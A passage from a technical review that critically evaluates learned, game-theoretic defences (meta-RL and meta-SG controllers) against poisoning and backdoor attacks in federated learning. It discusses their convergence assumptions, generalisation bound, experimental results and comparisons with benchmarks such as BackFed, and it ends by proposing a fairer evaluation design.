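The exact equilibrium is hard to compute and may not exist. Pan and colleagues note that even a local solution can be missing in games where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Li and colleagues therefore aim for a *first-order* equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain much by a small change. With no limits on the parameters, the condition is

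$$\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_D \rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_A \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

for every attack type, where $\mathcal{L}_D$ and $\mathcal{L}_A$ are the two sides' expected rewards after adaptation and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance.

Their theorem states that, under four assumptions, the algorithm reaches such a point in expectation with

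- on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ passes of the outer loop,
- on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples per pass, and
- on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps in each inner loop.

Li and colleagues say that this matches the best known efficiency for nested problems of this kind, but it still takes a lot of computation. Halving the tolerance multiplies the number of passes by four and the samples per pass by 16, so the total rises 64-fold, before counting the slight increase in the length of the inner loop. Each sample is a full simulated run of federated training. If all the unknown constants were 1, a tolerance of 0.1 would take 100 passes with 10,000 runs each. The experiments also used 100 passes, but with only ten runs per pass, or up to about 200 per pass if every learning step used a new run.

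The guarantee applies to at least one of the controllers the algorithm produces, but not necessarily to the last one, which it returns. This is common in theorems of this type. A server could address this by testing several saved controllers, but it would need a good measure of which one is best.

### How well the assumptions fit

The first assumption is *strict competition*. In every situation, the defender's reward must be a fixed linear function of the attacker's, with a negative slope:

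$$r_D = c \cdot r_A + d, \qquad c < 0$$

Untargeted poisoning comes close to this, but backdoor attacks do not, as discussed under the reward. The match for untargeted poisoning is not exact because the attacker's formal reward counts only the loss on the malicious clients' own data. However, the experiments spread these clients evenly over the data groups, so the two losses should be similar.

The mismatch is plainer in the workshop paper's model of backdoor attacks. The attacker minimises a weighted sum of the loss on ordinary data and the loss on triggered data, because a backdoor is more useful in a model that people want to use. The server and the attacker therefore both gain when ordinary accuracy rises, which cannot happen in a strictly competitive game.

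The game fits mixed attacks even less well, because Li and colleagues treat all malicious clients as one player with one combined objective. An attacker who wants to ruin the model and one who wants to hide a backdoor in it have conflicting aims, and the paper's results suggest that their attacks interfere with each other. With plain averaging on CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy was 0.78 under DBA alone but 0.18 when other clients carried out LMP at the same time. For BFL, it fell from 1.0 to 0.82 when others used IPM. Two independent attackers would make this a three-player game, which has different equilibria.

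The theorem relies on strict competition, where the players' interests are exactly opposed, to simplify a calculation. When the server changes its policy, its reward changes both because the new policy does better or worse against the current attack and because the attacker then changes the attack. Under strict competition, the algorithm can ignore the second effect for small changes. At the attacker's best response, a small change in the attack makes no difference to the attacker's reward or, therefore, to the server's.

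If the server's and attacker's interests are not opposed, ignoring the attacker's response can lead the server in the wrong direction. Suppose the server's reward is $\theta - \phi$ and the attacker's best response is always $\phi = 2\theta$. If the algorithm treats $\phi$ as fixed, raising $\theta$ by 1 appears to increase the reward by 1, so it raises $\theta$. But the attacker responds by raising $\phi$ by 2, and the reward falls by 1. This could happen with a backdoor attack if a tighter clipping norm pushed the attacker towards a stealthier backdoor that did more harm.

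The theorem's second assumption is that rewards change smoothly as either side adjusts its parameters. The third is the *Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition*. It requires the slope of the attacker's reward to be steep wherever the attack is far from the best one. More precisely, for some constant $\mu > 0$,

$$\frac{1}{2\mu}\lVert \nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_A \rVert^2 \ \ge\ \max_{\phi'} \mathcal{L}_A(\phi') - \mathcal{L}_A(\phi)$$

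An attacker who keeps improving in small steps then always reaches the best attack, because learning cannot get stuck at an inferior one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this condition lacks theoretical justification for problems like theirs. They cite an experiment from an earlier paper, co-written by two of them, in which the rewards in meta-reinforcement learning satisfied the condition.

Together, the assumptions imply that the best attack shifts gradually as the defence changes. Even the small game above violates them, because its best attack jumps from quiet to loud when $x$ passes 0.4. A federated system could behave the same way, for instance if a slightly tighter clipping norm made a completely different tactic worthwhile. If learning gets stuck on an inferior attack, the server trains against an opponent that is too weak, and its defence seems safer than it is.

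The published form of the condition also seems to contain an error. Li and colleagues require the same inequality for the defender's reward, again with a maximum over attacks. At the attacker's best response, both slopes are zero, so the two inequalities together would make that attack the best one for the defender as well. Under strict competition, this can only be true if the choice of attack makes no difference. The second inequality presumably needs a minimum instead. The error is probably repairable, but the proof also uses the maximum, so it would need correcting in several places.

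The fourth assumption is a set of technical conditions, such as bounded gradients and unbiased estimates for the attacker. The proof places no limits on the attacker's parameters, but the accompanying proof that a first-order equilibrium exists requires them to lie in a bounded set.

The controller may still perform well, but a first-order guarantee would be weak even if every assumption held. For example, if a policy with parameter $\theta$ earns a reward of $\theta^2$, the slope is zero at $\theta = 0$, even though that is the worst possible choice. The condition rules out only first-order gains from small steps, so better policies may exist further away.

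The theorem also covers a different algorithm from the one used in the experiments. That algorithm adapts with one gradient step and calculates how the step affects the final reward, which requires second derivatives. The experiments use Reptile, which omits these derivatives, and take ten adaptation steps. Li and colleagues accept that the resulting estimates are biased but argue that they still point towards improvement. The theorem assumes that gradients are estimated directly from complete runs, whereas TD3 gets them from a critic that may be wrong. The evidence that the controller works is therefore experimental.

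### A bound for attacks outside the training set

Li and colleagues also bound how much a controller's performance can change when it meets a new attack. Suppose it has trained against $m$ attacks and meets attack number $m+1$. The difference between its expected reward against the new attack and its average over the training attacks is at most

$$\frac{2\eta G^2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert d_{m+1} - d_i \rVert_{TV} \;+\; \frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,\Big\lVert d_{m+1} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i \Big\rVert_{TV}$$

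where $d_i$ describes how runs unfold under attack $i$, leaving out the controller's own choices, and $G$ is a limit on the size of the gradients. The *total variation* distance, marked TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The first term covers differences in how the controller adapts, and the second covers differences in how well the adapted controller does.

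It is reasonable to expect that an attack resembling those in training should produce similar results, but the bound guarantees little because it uses the distance between whole runs. Suppose two attacks are 0.2 apart in each round. If rounds were independent, their distance over 200 rounds would be at least 0.98. Attacks whose updates never coincide have a distance of 1, even if they do the same damage.

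With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 200$, the factor in front of the second term is about 86.6. The proof assumes rewards of at most 1 per round, so the highest possible discounted total is also about 86.6. At a distance of 1, the bound therefore allows any result, including complete failure. A useful bound would need a distance that measures an attack's effect on the model instead of the exact updates.

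The new attack in this result may be unfamiliar to the controller, but it also has a fixed policy, which does not change in response to the controller. The bound therefore covers new scripted attacks and learned attacks that have stopped learning, but not an attacker who continues to train against the deployed controller.

### Meta-SG against meta-RL

Li and colleagues compared three controllers to find out whether training against learning attackers helps. Meta-RL was trained on runs without an attack and on four scripted attacks: IPM, LMP, BFL and DBA. Meta-SG was trained only against learning attackers, and meta-SG+ was trained on all of these cases. Each controller then adapted to a real run on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

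Meta-SG clearly outperformed meta-RL against the learned untargeted attack on both datasets. According to the main text, meta-RL adapted slowly on MNIST and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10, although the appendix describes the adaptation as gradual. Meta-SG also did well against LMP and IPM, which were not used in its training, and its results were only slightly worse than those of meta-SG+, which was trained on both. This supports the use of learned attacks as stand-ins for unknown ones. Li and colleagues present these comparisons as curves without final figures, so the exact gaps are hard to state.

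The comparison does not show that the game itself was responsible, because meta-SG was trained against learned attacks and meta-RL was not. That experience alone would probably give meta-SG some advantage. A fairer test would include a controller trained, without the inner loop, on learned attacks that were frozen beforehand. If it did as well as meta-SG, the server could skip retraining the attackers in every iteration.

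The order of training in the tests also favoured the server. The attacker trained against the controller's starting policy before the first real round, and did not train again when the controller adapted to the attack. The attacker's updates still varied with the state of the model, but it had learned them against the starting policy, whereas the game assumes that the attacker responds to the adapted one.

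Li and colleagues also tested meta-SG on MNIST against an adaptive version of LMP that has access to the honest clients' updates in every round. The table shows this result alongside the earlier ones for learned attacks that choose either three numbers or one.

| Attack | In training? | Accuracy after 250 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, three numbers | Yes | 0.8652 |
| Adaptive LMP | No | 0.8692 |
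| Learned, one number | No | 0.8721 |

Meta-SG did even better against the unseen attacks, though by at most 0.7 percentage points. Li and colleagues find this interesting, but a simpler explanation is that the unseen attacks were slightly weaker.

All three results are within about four points of the 0.9016 that plain averaging reached without an attack. This is encouraging, but the test includes no other defence, so it is unclear how much the controller helped. A fixed trim rate might also have scored 0.87 against adaptive LMP. Li and colleagues say they built two adaptive attacks of their own because they found very few with usable public code.

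### Other ways to use a game

Meta-SG is one of several defences based on games, and the others differ in what the server commits to. *FedGame* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) considers "dynamic" backdoor attackers, who adapt their strategy to the defence. It uses a *minimax* game, in which the defender minimises the greatest harm an attacker can do. Jia and colleagues criticise earlier defences that try to detect and exclude corrupted clients, because strategic attackers can adapt to them.

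The main attraction of *FedGame* is a proof by Jia and colleagues that, under assumptions they call mild, a model trained with their defence during a backdoor attack stays close to one trained without an attack. Li and colleagues' theorem gives no such guarantee. A close model may still contain a backdoor, so the value of the guarantee depends on how small the distance is. Jia and colleagues also report that FedGame was much more robust than existing defences on several datasets. FedGame deals only with backdoors, whereas meta-SG is also meant for untargeted and mixed attacks.

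MixTailor, in which Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues choose an aggregation rule at random, is closer to the small game with two trim rates. Using the accuracies in the first table, a server that tossed a fair coin between the two trim rates would have an expected accuracy of at least 0.55 without any learning, compared with 0.58 for the best random choice and 0.50 for the best fixed one.

The attacker must not be able to predict which rule is chosen. If the attacker could infer the choice from the shared model in time to exploit it, much of the benefit would disappear. Choosing a new rule in every round reduces this risk. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues prove that training with MixTailor converges for both i.i.d. and non-i.i.d. data, and they say the method adds no settings to tune. This makes it a natural alternative to a learned controller, which needs lengthy pre-training.

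A server could also use a game model to decide which clients to protect. *Client-Level Defense Placement for Adversarially Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ambreth, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) studies a defender who has the resources to protect only some of them. In federated reinforcement learning, clients jointly train a policy for a task such as controlling a simulated robot, so the results may not carry over to image classifiers.

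The defender commits to a plan, and the attacker scouts the clients, forms beliefs about which are protected and picks targets. The scouting is imperfect and protection sometimes fails, so both sides lack information. In the game of Li and colleagues, only the server is uncertain.

Finding the best plan is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. With ten clients and a budget for three, there are only 120 plans, and the defender can check them all. With 100 clients and a budget for ten, there are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$. For larger systems, Ambreth and colleagues therefore compare a limited set of candidate plans by random simulation. They estimate the attacker's response with a method guaranteed to find an attack that does at least half as much damage as the best one. The true damage could be up to twice the estimate, which might lead the defender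 to prefer the wrong plan.

In tests on three simulated control tasks, their method was better than random selection and two bandit algorithms at choosing which clients to protect. It also worked with robust aggregation on the server. A controller like meta-SG could in principle set the trim rate and clipping norm while a second game decided which clients to protect. The two would affect each other, because protecting the most influential clients changes which attacks remain worthwhile.

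Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, try to change the clients' payoffs. Their defence, FedBBA, combines a minimax game with reputation scores and incentives that reward honest participation and penalise malicious behaviour. These incentives may discourage clients who would misbehave for a small gain, but they are less likely to deter an attacker who values a working backdoor more than any reward the server can offer.

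## How learned settings compare with fixed ones in experiments

Li and colleagues ran the main experiment so far on whether a learned controller protects a model better than a well-chosen fixed setting. They tested their meta-RL controller on CIFAR-10.

The simulated system had 100 clients, and the server sampled ten of them in each round. The results cover 500 rounds, half of a full run, under seven conditions: no attack, each of the four scripted attacks alone, and two mixed attacks. Meta-RL had pre-trained on the first five conditions and adapted online in each test. The five baselines were plain averaging, the trimmed mean, FLTrust, norm clipping followed by the median, and FLTrust with neuron clipping. The last is the most natural comparison, because FLTrust is meant to stop untargeted poisoning and neuron clipping to remove backdoors.

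| Attack | FLTrust + neuron clipping: accuracy | FLTrust + neuron clipping: backdoor accuracy | Meta-RL: accuracy | Meta-RL: backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7100 | 0.1061 | 0.7053 | 0.0999 |
| IPM | 0.6656 | 0.0971 | 0.6862 | 0.0637 |
| LMP | 0.7075 | 0.1040 | 0.7109 | 0.0370 |
| BFL | 0.7100 | 0.1061 | 0.7106 | 0.0143 |
| DBA | 0.6618 | 0.9946 | 0.6699 | 0.2838 |
| IPM + BFL | 0.6817 | 0.0267 | 0.6949 | 0.0025 |
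| LMP + DBA | 0.6032 | 0.8422 | 0.6934 | 0.2136 |

An unattacked model has a backdoor accuracy of about 0.10, so reducing it below that adds little protection. By that standard, FLTrust with neuron clipping already protected against the mixture of IPM and BFL and every other attack except DBA. In the five conditions without DBA, the two defences also differed in accuracy by no more than about two points.

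The large differences are in the two DBA conditions. Under DBA alone, the model gave the attacker's label to almost every triggered image with the fixed defence, compared with 28% with meta-RL. When other clients carried out LMP at the same time, the figures were 84% and 21%. Meta-RL weakened the backdoor considerably, but a trigger that works about a quarter of the time can still do harm.

The fixed combination, FLTrust with neuron clipping, was a weak baseline in these two DBA conditions. Under DBA, adding neuron clipping raised backdoor accuracy above the 0.80 of FLTrust alone and reduced accuracy by four points. Li and colleagues used accuracy minus backdoor accuracy as the score for tuning, and the combination scored lowest of the five baselines on this measure in both conditions. The best baselines were plain averaging under DBA (−0.08) and FLTrust alone under the mixed attack (−0.06).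 Meta-RL scored 0.39 and 0.48 respectively, so it outscored all five baselines in both conditions.

Meta-RL's lead against untargeted poisoning depends on which defence it is compared with. It was 3 points more accurate than the trimmed mean under IPM and 9 points more accurate under LMP, but less than half a point ahead of FLTrust in both cases. Across all seven conditions, FLTrust alone had the highest accuracy in four and meta-RL in three.

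A tight fixed setting can reduce accuracy when there is no attack. In that case, clipping followed by the median had an accuracy of 0.53, compared with 0.71 for both plain averaging and meta-RL. Meta-RL avoided this 18-point loss and still resisted the attacks, which is the best evidence in the table for a defence that can loosen its settings.

### Backdoors on MNIST

A smaller test on MNIST compared the controller meta-SG with Krum and with CRFL, which clips the shared model and adds noise to it. The table gives backdoor accuracy after 250 rounds.

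| Attack | Krum | CRFL | Meta-SG |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFL | 0.8257 | 0.4253 | 0.0086 |
| DBA | 0.4392 | 0.2150 | 0.2256 |
| Learned backdoor attack | 0.9901 | 0.8994 | 0.2102 |

On MNIST, Meta-SG did far better than CRFL against BFL and the learned attack. Against DBA, CRFL was ahead by about one percentage point, too little to separate the two defences. No other fixed defence matched a controller against DBA on MNIST, but Li and colleagues did not include CRFL in the CIFAR-10 table. This omission matters because DBA produced nearly all of the controller's advantage on CIFAR-10.

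The MNIST table also does not report ordinary accuracy, so any of the three defences may have suppressed backdoors by damaging the model. This is a real concern for CRFL, which Li and colleagues run with a norm bound of 0.02 and a noise level of 0.001. If the bound applied to the whole model, as in the original method, even a network with 10,000 parameters would receive a noise vector of length 0.1, five times the model's maximum allowed length. They may have applied the bound to something else, such as the updates, but either way it is hard to know how well CRFL would have done with suitable settings.

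### Learned settings or a better combination?

The baselines in Li and colleagues' experiments include none of the dynamic defences that they describe as myopic. The results therefore compare learned settings only with fixed ones, and provide no evidence on whether learning is better than a hand-designed schedule such as clipping at the median length.

Even the comparison with fixed settings is indirect, because the controller combines norm clipping, the trimmed mean and neuron clipping, and no baseline uses all three. Suppose a clipping norm of 0.3, a trim rate of 0.2 and a neuron clip range of 4, fixed for the whole run, also reduced backdoor accuracy under DBA to 0.28. The controller's advantage would then come from combining the defences, which an engineer could do without reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues could have tested this easily by freezing the controller's average settings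 and rerunning the system, but they do not report which settings the controller chose.

The controller also had better information than the competing defences. On CIFAR-10 it had 200 root images, balanced across classes. According to the appendix, FLTrust received 100 images with a bias of 0.5, so about half came from one class. Because FLTrust depends entirely on its root data, this weaker data could easily explain meta-RL's lead of less than half a point against untargeted poisoning.

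Meta-RL had also trained against the backdoor attacks it was tested on, BFL and DBA. According to the captions of the trigger images, pre-training used the same trigger fragments as the DBA attackers. A real server would not have these fragments. Meta-SG did much worse when the trigger was unknown, so the 28% in the main table is probably optimistic for an unfamiliar attacker.

### Conflicting descriptions of the set-up

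The main text and the appendix disagree on several points that affect the results:

| Detail | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Clients that carry out untargeted poisoning | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Clients' data | Different ($q = 0.5$) | Similar (i.i.d.) |
| Clipping norm before the median | Best of seven values | 1 |
| Neuron clip range | Best of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 | 7 |
| Attacks used to pre-train meta-RL | IPM, LMP, BFL, DBA | IPM, LMP and a boosting attack (in one passage) |

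With ten malicious clients, about 6% of rounds contain three or more of them; with 20, about 32% do. A trim rate that suits the first case would often fail in the second. The difference in data matters just as much, because malicious updates are harder to detect when honest updates vary widely.

It is also unclear how carefully Li and colleagues tuned the baselines. They report a neuron clip range of 7, which is not among the values they say they searched, so the two descriptions cannot both be true of the same experiment. The clipping norm looks tuned, since the accuracy of 0.49 under DBA is close to the 0.52 they report elsewhere for a norm of 0.1. If they tuned one baseline for each attack and left another at its default, the table mixes comparisons with tuned and untuned baselines.

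The results for FLTrust with neuron clipping appear to include a copying error. Accuracy is 0.7100 and backdoor accuracy is 0.1061 both without an attack and under BFL. Two different runs are unlikely to match to four decimal places on both measures, especially since FLTrust alone had a backdoor accuracy of 1.0 under BFL. The comparison in that row is therefore unreliable.

DBA may also be stronger partly because it had more attackers. Li and colleagues used 20 malicious clients for DBA and five for BFL. A sample of ten clients includes at least one attacker in about 90% of rounds for DBA and 42% for BFL. They did not test DBA with five malicious clients or BFL with 20, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of splitting the trigger from the effect of using four times as many attackers.

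### Averages and single runs

Li and colleagues say they report average accuracy because it reflects learning speed as well as success. This suggests that they take the mean over all 500 rounds, which can hide how the model performs at the end. For example, a backdoor that works on 28% of triggered images in every round has a mean backdoor accuracy of 0.28. The mean is also 0.28 if the backdoor never works in the first 360 rounds and always works in the last 140, although the final model would then be worthless as a product.

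All defences started from the same model and used the same random seeds for sampling clients and data. This makes the comparison more precise, because no defence faced fewer attackers by chance. But the results describe only one sequence of clients, and Li and colleagues report no uncertainty intervals or repeated runs with other seeds.

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy near 0.70 has a standard error of about half a percentage point from the choice of images alone, before any variation in training. Meta-RL's lead of 0.06 points over FLTrust with neuron clipping under BFL and its deficit of 0.47 points without an attack are therefore too small to distinguish from noise. Sampling noise can't explain the 71-point gap in backdoor accuracy under DBA, although that gap could still depend on the set-up.

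In the tests against learned backdoor attacks, Li and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each defence before the first round, which is good practice. But only meta-SG changed during the run, so its attacker was the only one trained against an outdated version of the defence.

### What independent benchmarks add

No independent replication of meta-RL or meta-SG seems to be available, since the workshop paper by Pan and colleagues comes from the same project.

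Two benchmarks compare other defences under common conditions. *SoK* (2025) covers more than 32 attacks and defences, mostly chosen from highly cited work, which favours older methods over recent controllers. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) focuses on backdoors and uses a set-up close to that of Li and colleagues, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 100 clients, of which ten per cent are malicious and ten are sampled per round. None of the defences it tests is a learned controller, but its results provide a baseline for judging one.

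The next table gives backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. In the "one round" column, all the attackers act together in a single round and magnify their updates. In the other columns, they attack over 300 rounds, whenever the server selects them. The A3FL and IBA attacks optimise the trigger against the current shared model.

| Defence | Fixed trigger, one round | Fixed trigger, many rounds | DBA | A3FL | IBA |
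|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4 | 58.2 | 37.8 | 96.9 | 100.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 82.6 | 42.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Krum | 75.8 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 31.9 | 100.0 |
| Norm clipping | 0.0 | 48.9 | 9.5 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Robust learning rate | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.4 | 64.5 | 60.8 |

The results in the first two columns are a good argument for adaptive defence. The trimmed mean almost completely stopped the single-round attack but did worse than no defence against the slow attack, while Krum did the reverse. Magnified updates are easy to trim, but they are also close to one another, so Krum selects them as if they were honest. A server that always used one of these rules would be vulnerable to an attacker who knew which one.

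However, a hand-designed rule called *robust learning rate* handled both cases. For each parameter, it reverses the server's step if too few clients agree on the direction. It kept backdoor accuracy at 11% or less in both columns and was the only defence in the table with any effect on IBA. Li and colleagues cite it as a dynamic defence that adjusts the learning rate, but they leave it out of their experiments.

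The averages also make robust learning rate look somewhat better than it was. Dao and colleagues average over the last 30 rounds of the attack, but they also report the highest value in any round, which for robust learning rate was 100% under every attack in the table that lasted many rounds. A server that released its model after such a round would have released a working backdoor.

DBA was the weakest attack against plain averaging in this benchmark. Dao and colleagues explain that in the original DBA experiments all the attackers took part at the same time, so the pieces of the trigger reinforced each other. Random sampling breaks this coordination. Li and colleagues also sampled clients at random, but they had twice as many DBA attackers, and DBA reached a backdoor accuracy of 78% with plain averaging. Their largest result for learned tuning is therefore for an attack whose strength varies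 greatly with the set-up.

Krum's results vary just as much. Under a fixed trigger, Li and colleagues measured its backdoor accuracy at 83% on MNIST, while Dao and colleagues measured 5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on a collection of handwritten characters. The two teams used different shares of attackers and of poisoned data, and Dao and colleagues started the attack only after the model had converged. A ranking of defences from one set-up may therefore not hold in the other.

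Hand-designed schedules need independent tests too. FLAME, which clips at the median length, reduced backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% in its designers' experiments. In the benchmark, backdoor accuracy under a fixed trigger reached 84% with FLAME, compared with 58% for plain averaging. Only 4% of the updates that FLAME rejected were malicious. Malicious updates made up about 15% of the total in the rounds that contained any, so FLAME would have done better by rejecting clients at random.

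### The limits of perfect tuning

One defence in the benchmark, MultiKrum, comes close to having a perfectly tuned setting. Dao and colleagues gave it the exact number of malicious updates in each round, and it rejected that many. No controller could determine this number so precisely, especially not those of Li and colleagues, which do not observe the updates.

With this information, MultiKrum reduced backdoor accuracy to 12% under a fixed trigger and 3% under DBA. But about 17% of the updates it rejected were honest, so it accepted an equal number of malicious ones. Backdoor accuracy was still 61% under A3FL and 100% under IBA. Even with exactly the right setting, a rule can fail to separate attackers from honest clients. Against attacks like IBA, tuning such a rule better would not help, and the server needs a different one.

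The benchmark is a limited guide to learned tuning. The attackers do not know the aggregation rule, so even the optimised triggers target the model rather than the defence. Dao and colleagues also kept each defence close to its original settings, so better tuning might have improved some of them. They assume that the server has no clean data because, they argue, holding it would conflict with the privacy that federated learning promises. This assumption excludes the controllers of Li and colleagues, which need root data for pre-training.

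### Small images and small systems

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how 50 papers tested their defences and found six common weaknesses. About 30% of the papers relied on MNIST, which is so easy to learn that a model may stay accurate under attack even without the defence. About half used similar data for every client, and about 40% used only simple attacks.

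Li and colleagues avoid the last problem by including attackers that learn, although their main CIFAR-10 table contains only scripted attacks. Their experiments share some of the other problems. Each client takes a single training step per round, which is a slow way to train. According to Khan and colleagues, this gives attackers more time and leads to larger losses of accuracy. Attacks may therefore look more damaging, and defences more valuable, than they would in a system that trains faster.

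Li and colleagues also report only the shared model's overall accuracy. If a tight clipping norm or a high trim rate mainly removes the contributions of clients with unusual data, the model could perform poorly for those clients while its overall accuracy hardly changes. Only 4% of the papers in the review measured performance for individual clients.

The benefit of learned settings may depend most on the size of the system. Khan and colleagues simulated a language task with data from 342,477 Stack Overflow users, of whom 50 took part in each round. An untargeted attack had no effect, even with plain averaging. They argue that an attacker has the resources to control only a small share of the clients in a system this large. A learned controller would then have almost no room to improve results under untargeted poisoning, and any mistake it made would only worsen them.

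Nobody appears to have tested Li and colleagues' controllers outside MNIST and CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues list language tasks and large generative models as future work, although some systems that learn client weights have worked on restaurant or film reviews. Dao and colleagues' software offers a suitable test bed because it supports next-word prediction with 83,293 Reddit clients, but the models there have fewer than 20 million parameters, far fewer than a modern large language model.

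### A fair test of learned tuning

A fair test would compare the controller, fixed settings and schedules using the same defences (norm clipping, the trimmed mean and neuron clipping), so that any difference in results came from how the settings were chosen. The schedules should include clipping at the median length and adaptive robust clipping. Robust learning rate, a defence outside this set, would be a useful comparison.

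Two further versions of the controller would show what it had learned. One would keep its average settings fixed for the whole run. The other would replay the sequence of settings from an earlier run, regardless of what happened in the current one. If the fixed version did as well as the live controller, changing the settings every round would add nothing beyond finding a good fixed setting. If the replayed version did as well, a preset schedule would be enough. The live controller would have to clearly outperform both versions to show that it gained something by responding to the state of the model.

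Fixed and learned settings should also get the same tuning budget. Pre-training for CIFAR-10 took at least 500,000 simulated rounds, equivalent to 1,000 runs of 500 rounds. A grid of 350 fixed combinations needs far fewer runs, because the server can try all five neuron clip ranges on the same finished model. Each attack takes only 70 runs, one for each pair of clipping norm and trim rate, so the five conditions on which meta-RL trained would take 350. With the controller's budget, an engineer could search the entire grid in the same simulator, repeat the search with a second seed and still have 300 runs left. The engineer would then have to choose one combination for all attacks, because a real server does not know which attack it will face. Reporting the best combination for each attack in hindsight would also help, much as the comparison by Haque and colleagues shows how far their rule-choosing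 system falls short of the best single rule.

Every method should have the same root data and the same knowledge of the attack. The final tests should use triggers unseen during tuning, and proportions of attackers both inside and outside the range used for training.

For each defence, a new attacker should train against the version the server deploys, using the same amount of computation each time. If a controller adapts online, the attacker should train on complete runs, including the adaptation period, so it can learn to mislead the controller or delay its attack. The main result for each defence would be its performance against the strongest attack found. An attacker with too little training makes any defence look good, so the test should also show that further training no longer improved the attack.

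The number of seeds depends on the differences that matter. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. If each defence runs with $n$ independent seeds, the difference between two averages has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \text{ points}$$

With eight seeds this is half a point, so a one-point gap would be just large enough to notice. Three seeds would be more than enough to detect a gap as large as the one under DBA, if that gap persisted under the other conditions.

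Each result should include ordinary accuracy and backdoor accuracy from the same run, at the end and at the worst point, and accuracy for each class and client. A run without an attack is also essential, because most operators will face no attack most of the time.

Experiments should also report running time. Li and colleagues call the execution of their policy lightweight, which is plausible for a small network that outputs three numbers, but they report no times. The total would also include pre-training, the generative model and the reconstruction of clients' images. A median-based clipping norm needs only the lengths of ten updates, which the server can calculate and sort almost instantly.
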